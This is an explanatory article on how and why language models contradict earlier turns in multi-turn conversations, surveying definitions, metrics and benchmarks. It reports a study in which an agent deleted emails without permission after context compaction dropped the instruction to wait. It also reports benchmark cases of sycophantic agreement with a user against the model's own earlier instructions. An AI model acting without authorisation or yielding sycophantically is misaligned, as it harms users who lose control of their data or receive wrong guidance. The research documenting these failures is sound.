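# Contradictions in Multi-Turn Conversations Generated by Language Models

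## What counts as a contradiction in a conversation

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a piece of writing. Their replies are usually fluent and relevant, but in a longer conversation a model sometimes contradicts its own earlier replies, what the user wrote, or common knowledge. These kinds of contradiction arise in different ways and need different checks.

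In an invented conversation, Dana plans a dinner with a chat assistant over eight turns, where a turn is one message by one participant. In turn 1 Dana writes that she is a vegetarian, that six friends are coming on Saturday and that her flat has no freezer, and she asks for a main course. In turn 2 the assistant recommends a tomato lasagne and writes that the recipe contains no egg and that tomatoes are native to Italy. In turn 3 Dana asks how to make the filling, and in turn 4 the assistant tells her to beat in the recipe's two eggs. In turn 5 she asks for a starter, and in turn 6 the assistant writes that, since she eats meat, ham with melon would suit her. In turn 7 she asks for a dessert she can shop for early, and in turn 8 the assistant recommends buying ice cream on Thursday and keeping it at her flat until Saturday.

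All four replies contain errors. The reply about eggs in turn 4 is a self-contradiction because it cannot be true together with the assistant's own earlier message about the same recipe. The reply about ham in turn 6 is a partner contradiction because it conflicts with something Dana wrote about herself. The reply about ice cream in turn 8 is a commonsense contradiction. Dana never mentioned ice cream, and the reply conflicts with what she wrote only when a reader adds that ice cream melts outside a freezer. A reply can also be a commonsense contradiction regardless of the history, meaning the turns that came before it, if it conflicts directly with everyday knowledge. The reply about tomatoes in turn 2 is a factual error. Tomatoes come from the Americas, but neither participant had written anything about that, so the reply is false without contradicting an earlier turn.

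These definitions closely follow the one-sentence definitions that trained annotators applied when labeling chatbot errors turn by turn in *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022). *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) rewrote them as instructions for ChatGPT-3.5. Under these instructions, a false statement about the world is not by itself a self-contradiction. A difference of opinion is not a partner contradiction, so the assistant may praise mushrooms to a user who hates them. Asking Dana again how many guests she expects is a partner contradiction, even though a question asserts nothing, because it shows that the assistant has lost track of her earlier answer.

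A reply counts as a commonsense contradiction if a vast majority of people would agree that it makes no sense. The line between common and specialist knowledge therefore depends on which people are counted. ChatGPT-3.5 drew this line oddly when it labeled a chatbot's reply a commonsense contradiction because a certain dormitory was not the largest in Chicago, which hardly anybody knows either way. The tomato error could fall on either side of the line, depending on how much one expects people to know about tomatoes.

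Kinds of contradiction can overlap. *I like fish, especially dolphins* (Nie, Williamson and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the DECODE benchmark, includes a dialogue in which a chatbot says it is a stay-at-home mom and, in its next reply, that it has no children yet. The chatbot contradicts itself, but a reader has to know what "stay-at-home mom" ordinarily means to notice. *CDConv* (2022), a benchmark of Chinese conversations, divides contradictions differently, with separate categories for a message that contradicts itself and for a chatbot that confuses the two speakers' roles.

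### Two statements that cannot both be true

In logic, two statements contradict each other if they cannot both be true. Aristotle specified that a thing cannot have and lack the same property at the same time and in the same respect (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Contradiction*, 2006). Logicians also distinguish contradictories from contraries. Exactly one of two contradictories is true, as with "She is sitting" and "She is not sitting." Contraries, such as "The dog is black" and "The dog is white," cannot both be true but can both be false. Research on dialogue uses "contradiction" for both.

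When two statements contradict each other, at least one is false, but the contradiction doesn't show which. Suppose the assistant says in turn 2 that tomatoes come from Italy, and Dana asks about their origin again in turn 9. If the assistant repeats Italy, its reply is consistent but false. If it says South America without correcting itself, the reply is true but contradicts turn 2. If it says India, the reply contradicts turn 2 and is also false. A program can therefore look for contradictions without knowing where tomatoes come from, but it needs that fact to decide which statement to reject.

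Taken strictly, the definition is too narrow. De Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008), in *Finding Contradictions in Text*, point out that "Sally sold a boat to John" and "John sold a boat to Sally" could both be true, since each might have sold the other a boat, yet most readers who see the sentences together think they conflict. De Marneffe and colleagues therefore count two sentences as contradictory when they are extremely unlikely to be true at once, provided both concern the same event. A sentence giving the diameter of Pluto's moon does not contradict one giving a different diameter for Titan.

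That requirement is harder to meet in conversation than in newspaper text because people rely on pronouns. If the assistant writes "it takes an hour" and later "it takes ten minutes", the two statements contradict each other only if "it" means the lasagne both times. As Nie and colleagues note, the word may even refer to something the other participant brought up, so a program that reads only one speaker's sentences can miss what it means. Pronouns can also cause false alarms. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) had GPT-4 look for errors in generated dialogues, and it repeatedly reported that a character's pronoun did not match the character's name. The dialogues' creators had swapped the names at random to add diversity, and a name does not determine a person's pronouns anyway.

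Vague words make contradictions even harder to identify, because there may be no fact of the matter about whether they apply. A person of borderline height could reasonably be called "tall" or "not tall". *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for model judges (general language models prompted to assess a conversation), deliberately uses such ambiguity in its tests. Its instructions ask for a self-contradiction made by shifting a qualifier, so that "primary factor" in an early turn becomes "one of several factors" in a later one. The two phrases are literally compatible, because the primary factor can be one of several, but the first leads the reader to believe something that conflicts with the second. A judge that applied the strict definition would miss the shift, and the benchmark would mark the judge wrong.

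A statement can also stop being true between turns. "The oven is free" can be true at six o'clock and false at seven. De Marneffe and colleagues found that many real contradictions between news texts came from updates such as a rising death toll. But the passage of time can't reconcile every pair of conflicting statements. Finch, Finch and Choi print a pilot conversation in which the 2021 chatbot Blender2 wrote that it had not been to church in a long time, then wrote in its next reply that it doubted it had ever been to a service in its life.

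Some apparent contradictions involve statements that nobody means literally. Someone who says "That's not a car, it's a Volkswagen" is objecting to the word "car" and knows that a Volkswagen is one. If Dana asks the assistant to play an innkeeper who has cooked for forty years, and later asks what it really is, the answer "a computer program" contradicts nothing, because the innkeeper's claims held only within the role-play. If a developer had instead given the chatbot a persona, a fixed character to keep up throughout, the same answer would count as a contradiction. *A Large Collection of Model-generated Contradictory Responses for Consistency-aware Dialogue Systems* (2024) treats contradictions of such outside facts as a separate type from contradictions of the preceding turns.

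*SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) describes a program that labels claims as statements, advice or hypotheticals before comparing them. It first checks for plain negations and opposites, whatever the labels, and then compares only claims with the same label. This stops it from treating "if you were a meat-eater" as a contradiction of "you are a vegetarian". But it can also miss conflicts between a statement and a piece of advice, such as when a model calls a recipe egg-free and then tells the user to beat in two eggs.

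### Contradiction and legitimate change

An assistant does not contradict itself when it revises an earlier claim because the user has changed plans. Shil and Samui give the example of a user who is launching a coffee brand with a slogan about fuelling the day, then asks to change it to one about relaxing, for a decaf line. The assistant should now describe the slogan and its audience differently. Their program looks for phrases such as "change that to" and leaves the superseded claim out of the comparison for that turn, but stores it because a later turn may refer to it.

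The assistant may also revise its own claims. If it writes "I was wrong about the tomatoes, they come from the Americas", it withdraws its claim from turn 2. If it simply writes "South America", both claims remain, and Dana has to notice the conflict and choose between them. The first is a correction and the second a contradiction, because only in the first does the speaker mark the change. Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, use a broader definition that counts changes of attitude as self-contradictions. This suits their main example, a dialogue agent that could not eat spicy food and later ate it every day, but it seems too broad for a speaker who explains what changed.

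An announced change of answer is not always an improvement, though. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on three sets of clinical questions. When models had first declined to choose an answer and were then given a suggestion, they adopted correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, which reached 50%. Such a reply may openly withdraw the earlier one, and so not count as a contradiction, but the change is almost no evidence of which answer is right.

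### How a chat model writes a turn

A chat model doesn't do any of this bookkeeping by default. When Dana sends turn 3, the software around the model joins the whole conversation into one text, with markers showing whether the user or the assistant wrote each message. It splits that text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end, and the model computes again from the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a token that marks the end of the turn. For turn 6 the procedure starts again from the transcript, which by then includes the two eggs.

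The model picks each token at random according to its probabilities, which is called sampling, so the same transcript can lead to different replies. Suppose that after the words "now beat in the" the model gives "ricotta" a probability of 70% and "eggs" 20%, since plenty of lasagne recipes use egg. Then Dana gets the eggs in one run out of five, even though the "no egg" in the transcript has already lowered their probability. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens, and at zero it always picks the likeliest one. Finch, Paek and Choi set it to zero because at higher values ChatGPT-3.5 gave different verdicts on the same reply. A temperature of zero removes the randomness, but it doesn't help when "eggs" is the likeliest token. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, can use those steps to look back at turn 2, but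 they generate the steps token by token in the same way.

The procedure does not keep a separate list of the assistant's commitments. The game of Twenty Questions in *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025) is a clear example of this gap. The model must pick a secret word from a fixed set and then answer yes-or-no questions about it. A person would keep the word in mind. If the model never writes the word down, nothing in the transcript establishes which word it is, and each answer only has to be consistent with the earlier ones. The program that runs the game does track which words are still possible, and the model loses as soon as an answer contradicts the earlier ones.

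Developers can add a record of earlier messages or a check for contradictions. Shil and Samui have a language model turn each message into short entries such as "brand, has slogan, Morning Spark", labeled with the turn number, and they compare new entries with old ones. One of the chatbots that Finch, Finch and Choi studied drafted several replies, and a second model picked the least contradictory. Without a record or check like these, consistency depends on how well the model uses the transcript each time it replies.

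### Labels and scores

Much of the work on detecting contradictions borrows from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text entails, contradicts, or is neutral towards another. For example, "The recipe contains no egg" entails "The recipe contains no egg yolk", contradicts "The recipe calls for two eggs", and is neutral towards "The recipe contains garlic", which may or may not be true. For dialogue, Nie and colleagues merged entailment and neutral into a single label, "non-contradiction", because they only wanted to know whether a reply conflicts with the history. A literal reading can miss such conflicts. "The flat has no freezer" and "Keep the ice cream at the flat until Saturday" look neutral unless the reader infers that the ice cream would melt.

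Contradictions are rare, and this makes plain accuracy a poor score for a detector. In one standard NLI test set, de Marneffe and colleagues found 72 contradictions among 800 pairs of texts. A program that never reported any would be right 91% of the time and useless. Researchers therefore report precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags. Say that 100 turns contain 10 contradictions, and a detector flags 8 turns, of which 6 are real. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

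F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two. If 10 of 100 turns were contradictions, a detector that flagged every turn would have perfect recall but a precision of 0.10, and its F1 would be 0.18. Many papers multiply these scores by 100. In a 2023 test by Finch, Paek and Choi, ChatGPT-3.5 missed about seven in ten of the commonsense contradictions that people had marked, a recall of 29.1. Its precision was 43.8 and its F1 was 34.9.

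A detector's recall can depend on how much of the conversation it is given. The *VISTA* method (2025) checks the claims in a turn one at a time. On a sample of 250 contradictory and 250 consistent dialogues, models using it found contradictions they had previously missed once the prompt included the full history, with little loss of precision.

All these scores take human labels as the truth, and people disagree. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce. Imagine two people who label the same 100 turns. Each marks 10 as contradictions, and they give the same label to 90 turns. That sounds like a lot. But two people who each marked 10 turns at random would agree on about 82 of them (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82), so kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most there could have been:

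kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Two annotators checked 200 dialogues for Wen, Li and colleagues and reached a kappa of 0.76 on the quality of the contradictions, which ChatGPT had been asked to include. Mendonça and colleagues asked people whether the errors GPT-4 had reported in ordinary generated dialogues were real. On average the annotators accepted 86% of the reports, but their mean kappa was only 0.359, which the researchers call fair to moderate. Kappa can be this low despite the high acceptance rate because it corrects for chance agreement, and two people who each accept about 86% of the reports would agree roughly three times in four by chance. The annotators often disagreed about which reports were mistaken.

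## How often generated conversations contradict themselves

The most direct way to measure how often generated conversations contradict themselves is to have people read whole conversations and label every reply. Finch and colleagues did this for 2021 chatbots, using a method they named ABC-Eval (Annotation of Behaviors in Chat Evaluation). They started with six systems, dropped two that could not hold a satisfying conversation in a pilot, and asked 46 undergraduates to chat with the other four about anything they liked. This produced 400 conversations of about 30 turns each, with the chatbot writing about 15 of those turns.

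Professional annotators, not the students, did the labeling. For each task, they first practiced on three conversations that the researchers had written. The researchers showed them their mistakes and, for most tasks, turned away anyone who mislabeled three or more replies in the last practice conversation. The annotators then answered yes-or-no questions about every chatbot reply, such as whether the chatbot had contradicted itself.

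Finch and colleagues found commonsense errors in about 15 to 20% of the replies. They give a single figure of about 5% of replies for self-contradictions, partner contradictions and needless repetitions, and it is unclear whether that is the rate for each kind or for all three together. The figure is therefore only a rough guide to how often these chatbots contradicted themselves or the student.

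The students rated each conversation from 1 to 5, and the researchers tested how well the share of replies with each label predicted those ratings. The strongest predictors included commonsense errors, contradictions, irrelevant replies and emotional misunderstandings. How often a chatbot used encyclopedic facts, or got them wrong, predicted the ratings poorly. When the researchers put all the labels into one model, commonsense errors still helped predict the ratings beyond what the other labels did. So people seem to mind a chatbot that makes no sense more than one that gets a fact wrong, though the students may not have noticed the wrong facts. The study covered only four chatbots, and Finch and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for others.

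### From one reply to a whole conversation

An error rate of 5% sounds low, but a conversation contains many replies. If each reply has a probability p of containing a contradiction, and the replies are independent of one another, then all n replies are free of contradictions with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one contradiction is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.95^15 ≈ 0.54

At 5% per reply, slightly more than half of conversations with 15 chatbot replies would contain a contradiction. At 1% the figure would be 14%, and at 15%, the lower end of the range for commonsense errors, it would be 91%. In conversations with 40 replies, 33% would contain a contradiction even at 1% per reply.

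However, contradictions probably cluster, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. Some chatbots make more of them than others, and a chatbot that invents a life story for itself has more statements it could contradict. One contradiction can also lead to another. Once the transcript of Dana's conversation contains both "no egg" and "two eggs", anything definite the assistant writes about eggs in the lasagne conflicts with one of them. At the same average rate, clustering lowers the share of conversations with at least one contradiction. Suppose that half of all conversations had a 10% chance of a contradiction per reply and the other half had none. The average would still be 5%, but only about 40% of the conversations would contain a contradiction.

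The chance of a contradiction probably also rises during a conversation, since the first reply has no earlier reply to contradict and the fifteenth has fourteen. This makes almost no difference to the calculation above. If the chance rose steadily from 0 to 10% over the 15 replies, the result would still be 54%. But applying the 5% to a conversation of 50 replies would give too low an estimate, because the later replies would be riskier than that.

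### What changed with GPT-3.5

In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça and colleagues read 100 dialogues from SODA, a collection of more than 1.5 million conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote, and compared the problems they found with those of the chatbots in the ABC-Eval study. The columns add up to more than 100% because a response can have more than one problem.

| Problem | Chatbots from 2021 | GPT-3.5 in SODA |
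|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 71% |
| Coherence | 15% | 14% |
| Commonsense | 28% | 12% |
| Repetition | 7% | 8% |
| Relevance | 48% | 0% |
| Fluency | 1% | 0% |
| Other, such as lack of empathy | 13% | 6% |

The researchers count a response as incoherent if it contradicts or ignores earlier information. GPT-3.5 gave incoherent responses about as often as the older chatbots, but it made far fewer errors of other kinds. The researchers found one typo in all 100 dialogues, and almost every response was relevant. Coherence problems therefore appeared in about half of GPT-3.5's flawed responses (14 of every 29), compared with just over a quarter for the older chatbots (15 of every 53). Speakers contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted their partners. In one dialogue, a character who was moving out of the country said that the two speakers would still be close together.

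Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, had three members of their lab rate 100 SODA dialogues, each as a whole. None marked any dialogue as ungrammatical, and most of the dialogues were coherent and made sense. The paper argues that the standard benchmarks for dialogue evaluation had fallen behind because they still mainly tested whether responses were fluent and relevant. An evaluator could do well on those benchmarks by spotting the faults of old chatbots and still miss a fluent reply that contradicts an earlier one.

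The comparison with the older chatbots shows a broad shift, but published error rates for those chatbots differ. Mendonça and colleagues report a commonsense error rate of 28% for the 2021 chatbots, while Finch and colleagues report 15 to 20% for the same systems. For irrelevant replies, the rates are 48% and 10 to 20%, respectively. The two teams must have grouped or counted the errors differently.

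The conversations also differ because GPT-3.5 wrote both sides of each SODA dialogue from a short story it had written first, so it never had to respond to a person who might say something unexpected. SODA dialogues are also short, averaging four turns in the sample that the three lab members rated. They contain so little history to contradict that a coherence rate no better than that of chatbots in 30-turn conversations is hardly evidence of progress. GPT-4 later labeled 10,000 SODA dialogues, but those labels depend as much on GPT-4's accuracy as a checker as on the dialogues themselves.

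### MultiChallenge

Benchmarks for newer models mostly measure how often a model fails in conversations chosen because they are likely to be hard for it, rather than how often contradictions occur in general. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 such conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message that the tested model has to answer. In three of the four categories, the model has to follow an instruction from the first turn, use a detail the user mentioned in passing, or edit the right version of a document.

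The fourth category, self-coherence, tests for self-contradiction with 50 conversations. In one example, the assistant explains how to set up an e-reader and says that the user should register it after connecting to Wi-Fi. Later the user says that the e-reader is connected and asks whether all that's left is to choose a book. Most models agreed, contradicting the earlier instructions. So the category mainly tests for sycophancy, the tendency to give way to the user. It would not catch a model that contradicts its earlier replies without pressure from the user. The model under test also usually did not write the earlier replies. One of six models, chosen at random, wrote them, and human editors then revised the conversation.

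In the original paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of those six models on self-coherence, with 45%, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each scored 14%. These scores cannot be converted into rates for ordinary conversations, because the researchers kept only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed. That rule alone limited the six models' average score to about 50%. The number of turns made no visible difference to the scores, but the conversations were all fairly short, with at most ten turns.

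The method of judging also mattered a great deal. When the researchers gave a model judge the whole conversation and the criteria for passing, its verdicts on self-coherence matched those of human raters only 31% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Agreement rose to 94% when they wrote a yes-or-no question for each conversation, which the judge could answer from the final reply alone.

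Models have improved a lot since. In *MultiChallenge Update*, Gupta and Siegel (2026) revised 54 of the conversations to make them less ambiguous, switched to a better judge and tested newer models. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 66% overall. The following month, Scale Labs, which built the benchmark, listed Muse Spark at 76% on its *MultiChallenge* leaderboard. By October 2026 it listed GPT-6.1 Sol at 82% and Gemini 4 Argon at 79%, with margins of error of four to five points, so the order of the top models is uncertain. Reasoning before answering usually raises scores. GPT-5.1 scored 63% with reasoning and 51% without, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 37% at its highest reasoning setting and 56% with reasoning off.

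These are all overall scores, and self-coherence is only one of the four categories they combine. Gupta and Siegel found that most of the gains came from remembering details and following instructions, while self-coherence and version editing remained "stubbornly difficult". They reported this in March 2026, before the newest models came out, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 82% reflects fewer self-contradictions.

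Spoken conversations appear to be harder for models. *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) is a version for speech. Its self-coherence category covers facts, opinions and the model's persona in realistic conversations and leaves out prompts contrived to provoke a failure, which makes it a better test of everyday consistency. Gemini 4 Argon scored 58% on the spoken test in October 2026, 20 points below its score on the written one. But the two tests use different conversations and differ in one category, so not all of the gap comes from the medium.

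### Hy-MultiTurn

In longer conversations, a reply can also conflict with something the user said many turns earlier. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Tencent and Peking University, contains 209 Chinese conversations of 12 to 76 turns. In one, the user mentions in turn 2 that there is cat hair all over the couch. After about forty turns on unrelated subjects, the user asks in turn 45 for ten pretty flowers for the home, such as lilies and roses. Lilies are deadly to cats, so a reply that recommends them is a commonsense contradiction, like the ice cream in Dana's flat.

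Other tasks test whether a model tracks changes. In one, a user planning a subscription service changes the monthly price from 99 to 79, to 129, and back to 99, and then asks for the complete price list. Further tasks require the model to work out what "it" refers to many turns later, or to avoid taking an action whose conditions have not been met.

Ye and colleagues tested 22 model configurations between May and July 2026, scoring each reply by the weighted share of requirements it met and by whether it met all of them. GPT-5.5 scored highest on both measures, with 77% and 41%. Grok 4.5 was close behind, and the difference was not statistically significant. In one pet-safety task, Grok 4.5 recalled the cat mentioned earlier and identified lilies as toxic, but recommended other flowers that are also poisonous to cats. On tasks like this one, GPT-5.5 earned 71% of the available credit and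 Grok 4.5 earned 49%.

The 41% pass rate does not mean that the other 59% of replies contained contradictions, because a single task can have up to 176 requirements, some of them about formatting, and missing one is enough to fail. The researchers also kept only 209 of 1,340 candidate tasks, partly because those were difficult and separated strong models from weak ones. The scores cannot be compared with MultiChallenge scores, even for the same model, because the two benchmarks differ in language, length and pass criteria.

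A model's earlier replies also affect its results. In most Hy-MultiTurn tasks, each model continues from its own replies, so its mistakes stay in the history. Ye and colleagues removed those replies, leaving only the user's messages. On the tasks with changing prices and plans, the average score of 17 models rose from 61% to 75%, because the models' own summaries had kept outdated values that competed with the user's latest ones. On the tasks with a detail mentioned in passing, removing the replies lowered the average slightly, from 44% to 41%, while replacing them with GPT-5.5's replies raised it to 53%. GPT-5.5 tended to turn a casual remark into an explicit rule, such as choosing only pet-safe plants, which made it easier for the other models to apply later.

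To check whether their tasks resembled real failures, Ye and colleagues used a language model to label 1,875 conversations from a large Chinese chatbot. The model found a serious problem in 72% of them, and in 34% the problem was of a kind that Hy-MultiTurn tests. The researchers had first filtered the logs for conversations that had probably gone wrong, so neither figure is a rate for ordinary use. The figures do show that these failures happen to real users.

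### How consistent people are

None of the studies above measured how often people contradict themselves in conversation. Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) did, in *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, with a method called CoCoEval. They took 300 excerpts from transcripts of debates and of business, academic and government meetings. They gave a language model 30 turns and a summary of everything before them, and asked it to write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. OpenAI's o4-mini, acting as the judge, then rated both the real continuation and the simulated one.

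People scored 5.2 out of 10 for consistency, while GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored between 8.2 and 9.8 when the researchers simply asked for a human-like conversation. Contradictions lower this score, but so do repetition, factual errors and departures from the speakers' roles. When o4-mini counted specific errors, it found 0.17 self-contradictions per 30 turns of human conversation, or about one in every 180 turns. Needless repetitions were about four times as common. o4-mini found no self-contradictions in 300 conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote one turn at a time.

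That zero probably means "few" rather than "none", because the labels are unreliable. Five people also labeled 36 of the conversations, some real and some generated by GPT-4.1. They found an average of six self-contradictions in 1,080 turns, and o4-mini found four, but they largely disagreed about which conversations contained them. The rank correlation was 0.04 between o4-mini's counts and the human ones, and only 0.21 between the human annotators, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same ranking. GPT-5.1, used as the judge, found 12 or 15 self-contradictions in the same turns, depending on its settings.

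The models were also no better at imitating human inconsistency on request. Kamoi and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of typical lapses and told it to include them as often as people do, and its consistency score fell to 1.3 when it wrote one turn at a time. After they trained it further on real conversations, it scored 5.3, almost the same as people. But it reached that score mostly by repeating itself, which it did about five times as often as people, and it contradicted itself about half as often as they did. A model can therefore match the human consistency score while making quite different errors.

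One model wrote every speaker's lines in these conversations, whereas in an ordinary chat a person writes one side. GPT-4.1's error-free result is therefore easier to compare with SODA, where GPT-3.5 also wrote every speaker's lines. The comparison suggests that newer models make fewer coherence errors when they write the whole conversation, but it is loose because people judged the SODA dialogues and o4-mini judged these.

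Kamoi and colleagues also ran a small test on 25 real conversations between people and chatbots. They found 0.52 self-contradictions by the user per 30 turns. Users wrote about half of those turns, so the rate was roughly one in every 29 user messages. That is not far below the 5% for the chatbots of 2021, but a user who openly changes plans may count as contradicting an earlier message, and the labels again came from o4-mini. When GPT-4.1 played the user, they found no self-contradictions. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used a language model as the user when they first generated the MultiChallenge conversations, so the users in that benchmark may well be more consistent than real ones.

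## How a model loses or misreads what was said earlier

Researchers have found quite different causes for the same wrong reply, such as the assistant telling Dana that she eats meat. Her first message may no longer be part of the text the model receives, or it may be there but have almost no influence on the reply. The model may have connected the word "vegetarian" with one of her friends. If Dana had changed her diet halfway through the conversation, the model might be using what she said before the change.

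### Details that are no longer in the input

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the software has to shorten the history. The simplest way is to cut the oldest turns, which would remove the mentions of Dana's diet, her guests and her missing freezer. Many systems instead use a language model to summarise the conversation and then replace the old turns with the summary, which developers call compaction.

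*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) explains that summaries lose exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first, while the general pattern survives. A summary of Dana's conversation would probably mention a vegetarian dinner on Saturday and leave out the freezer, which seemed unimportant until she asked for a dessert. Summarising a summary loses more detail. *You don't need long context* (2026) gives the example of an agent (a model that can act through tools) that has to remember the results of coin tosses. No result can be worked out from the others, so a summary of fixed length must eventually leave some out, however good the summariser is.

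In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete but not to act until told. In 100 runs, the agent deleted nothing before the conversation reached 100,000 tokens. The software then compacted the history into a summary, and a scripted message such as "continue" told the agent to go on. It deleted emails without permission in 30 runs, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of runs with unauthorized deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions suggest that omission was not the only problem. In one session, the summary had also redescribed the task as deleting promotional emails.

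Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 such instructions, one at a time, into the first user message of long chats, coding sessions and research sessions. On average, the shortening methods kept 17% of them. Keeping only the five latest turns preserved none, since the instructions were in the first. On one dataset, the better summarisers kept about 90% of the instructions when the history was 10,000 tokens long, but the share fell as the history grew towards 100,000 tokens while the summaries stayed roughly the same length. The chats were somewhat artificial, because the researchers stitched each one together from about 128 unrelated conversations, but no method kept more than 29% of 126 instructions that occurred naturally in coding tasks.

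Summaries seem to omit requirements far more often than they reverse them. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to compare 269 requirements from real coding chats with the summaries that replaced those chats, and found only three that a summary contradicted. But an omission can still cause a contradiction later. If a summary leaves out the sentence saying that a flat has no freezer, the model will probably assume it has one.

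Some assistants keep old conversations and search them for relevant passages when the user writes something new. The search can miss the passage that matters. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) simulated six-month histories of about 4,300 turns each. In one, a user enjoys Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and from then on prefers direct frameworks. The conversation about the new job doesn't mention the new preference. When a keyword search supplied ten turns in place of the full history, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to 42%. The search found the conversation about the life event behind the change for 18.5% of the questions, while a random draw of the same size found it for 22.1%. The same problem could arise in Dana's conversation, because a search for "dessert" might well miss a sentence about a freezer.

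### Details that get too little weight

A model may not use the whole conversation history, even when all of it is in the input. A process called attention determines how much the model uses each part. For each token it is about to write, the model computes a score for every earlier token, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to those weights. It does this many times in parallel and over many layers. In a longer history, the same total weight is divided among more tokens.

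*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) measured the accuracy of three models over 100-turn dialogues, with 30 dialogues per model. With the full history in the input, the models were right about 60% of the time during the first five turns but only about 10% of the time after turn 20. Accuracy fell in every scenario, including one that stayed easy throughout. When the researchers replaced the history with a verified summary of the current state, accuracy stayed high. The models could therefore still do the task late in the dialogue, but the accumulated history interfered. This doesn't contradict the evidence against summaries, because systems in ordinary use rarely have summaries that are guaranteed to be correct.

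A drop in accuracy over several turns need not come from length, however. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on the same tasks and found that performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions came piece by piece than when they came all at once. The models tended to guess the missing details, give a complete answer too soon, and keep relying on it after the user had supplied the real details. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the drop shows a breakdown in communication rather than a lack of ability. They reduced it significantly by adding a component that used earlier interactions to rewrite the user's messages as explicit instructions. Both accounts are compatible with the view that a model's early guess can outweigh a fact stated later in the conversation.

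Models often use details from the middle of a long input less reliably than those near the beginning or end, an effect known as "lost in the middle". One possible explanation comes from research on how models link people and things to their attributes.

### Details attached to the wrong person or thing

To answer a question about Dana's friends, a model has to keep track of who is allergic to nuts and who dislikes mushrooms. Researchers call this binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied it in *Mixing Mechanisms* by giving models lists such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea" and then asking questions such as what Tim loves. A model could find the answer in three ways. It could use position, taking the fourth item because Tim is fourth. It could find the group that contains the word "Tim" and take the item from it. Or it could follow an internal pointer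 directly to "tea".

To tell these mechanisms apart, the researchers gave the model a second list, in which Ann came second and loved pie, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the model's internal state from just before it answered into the run on the first list. If the copied state held a position, the model should answer "jam", the second item in the first list. If it held Ann's name, the model should answer "ale", and if it held a direct pointer, the model should answer "pie". They tested nine models this way and found that all three mechanisms work together.

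In a list of 20 pairs, position largely determined the model's answer for the first and last pairs but accounted for only about 20% of its behaviour in the middle. Many of the answers that didn't exactly match any mechanism's prediction came from nearby pairs. The other two mechanisms gave sharper signals and compensated for much of this. But when the researchers put filler sentences between the pairs, up to 10,000 tokens in total, the mechanism that relies on names weakened, and the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, apart from the first pair. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this combination may explain the "lost in the middle" effect. They ran the filler test on a small model, Gemma 2 2B, so larger models may tolerate more filler. If Dana listed the diets of 20 guests, one would expect the model to swap the diets of neighbours in the middle of the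 list.

Tracking facts is harder when they change. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes and a series of steps, such as putting a watch into one box and removing a jar from another. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a model's internal state. Just before CodeLlama-13B answered a question about one box, the probes could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether an object was in that box, where guessing would give about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30%. The model gathered the relevant facts all at once when the question came, instead of keeping track of the boxes as it read.

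CodeLlama also handled removal crudely, marking the removed object with a kind of tag that made its name less likely in the answer, whichever box the question was about. If Dana takes basil out of the sauce but keeps it in the salad, a model that relies on such a tag could leave basil out of both. Tang and colleagues predicted several kinds of mistakes from this mechanism and confirmed them in tests.

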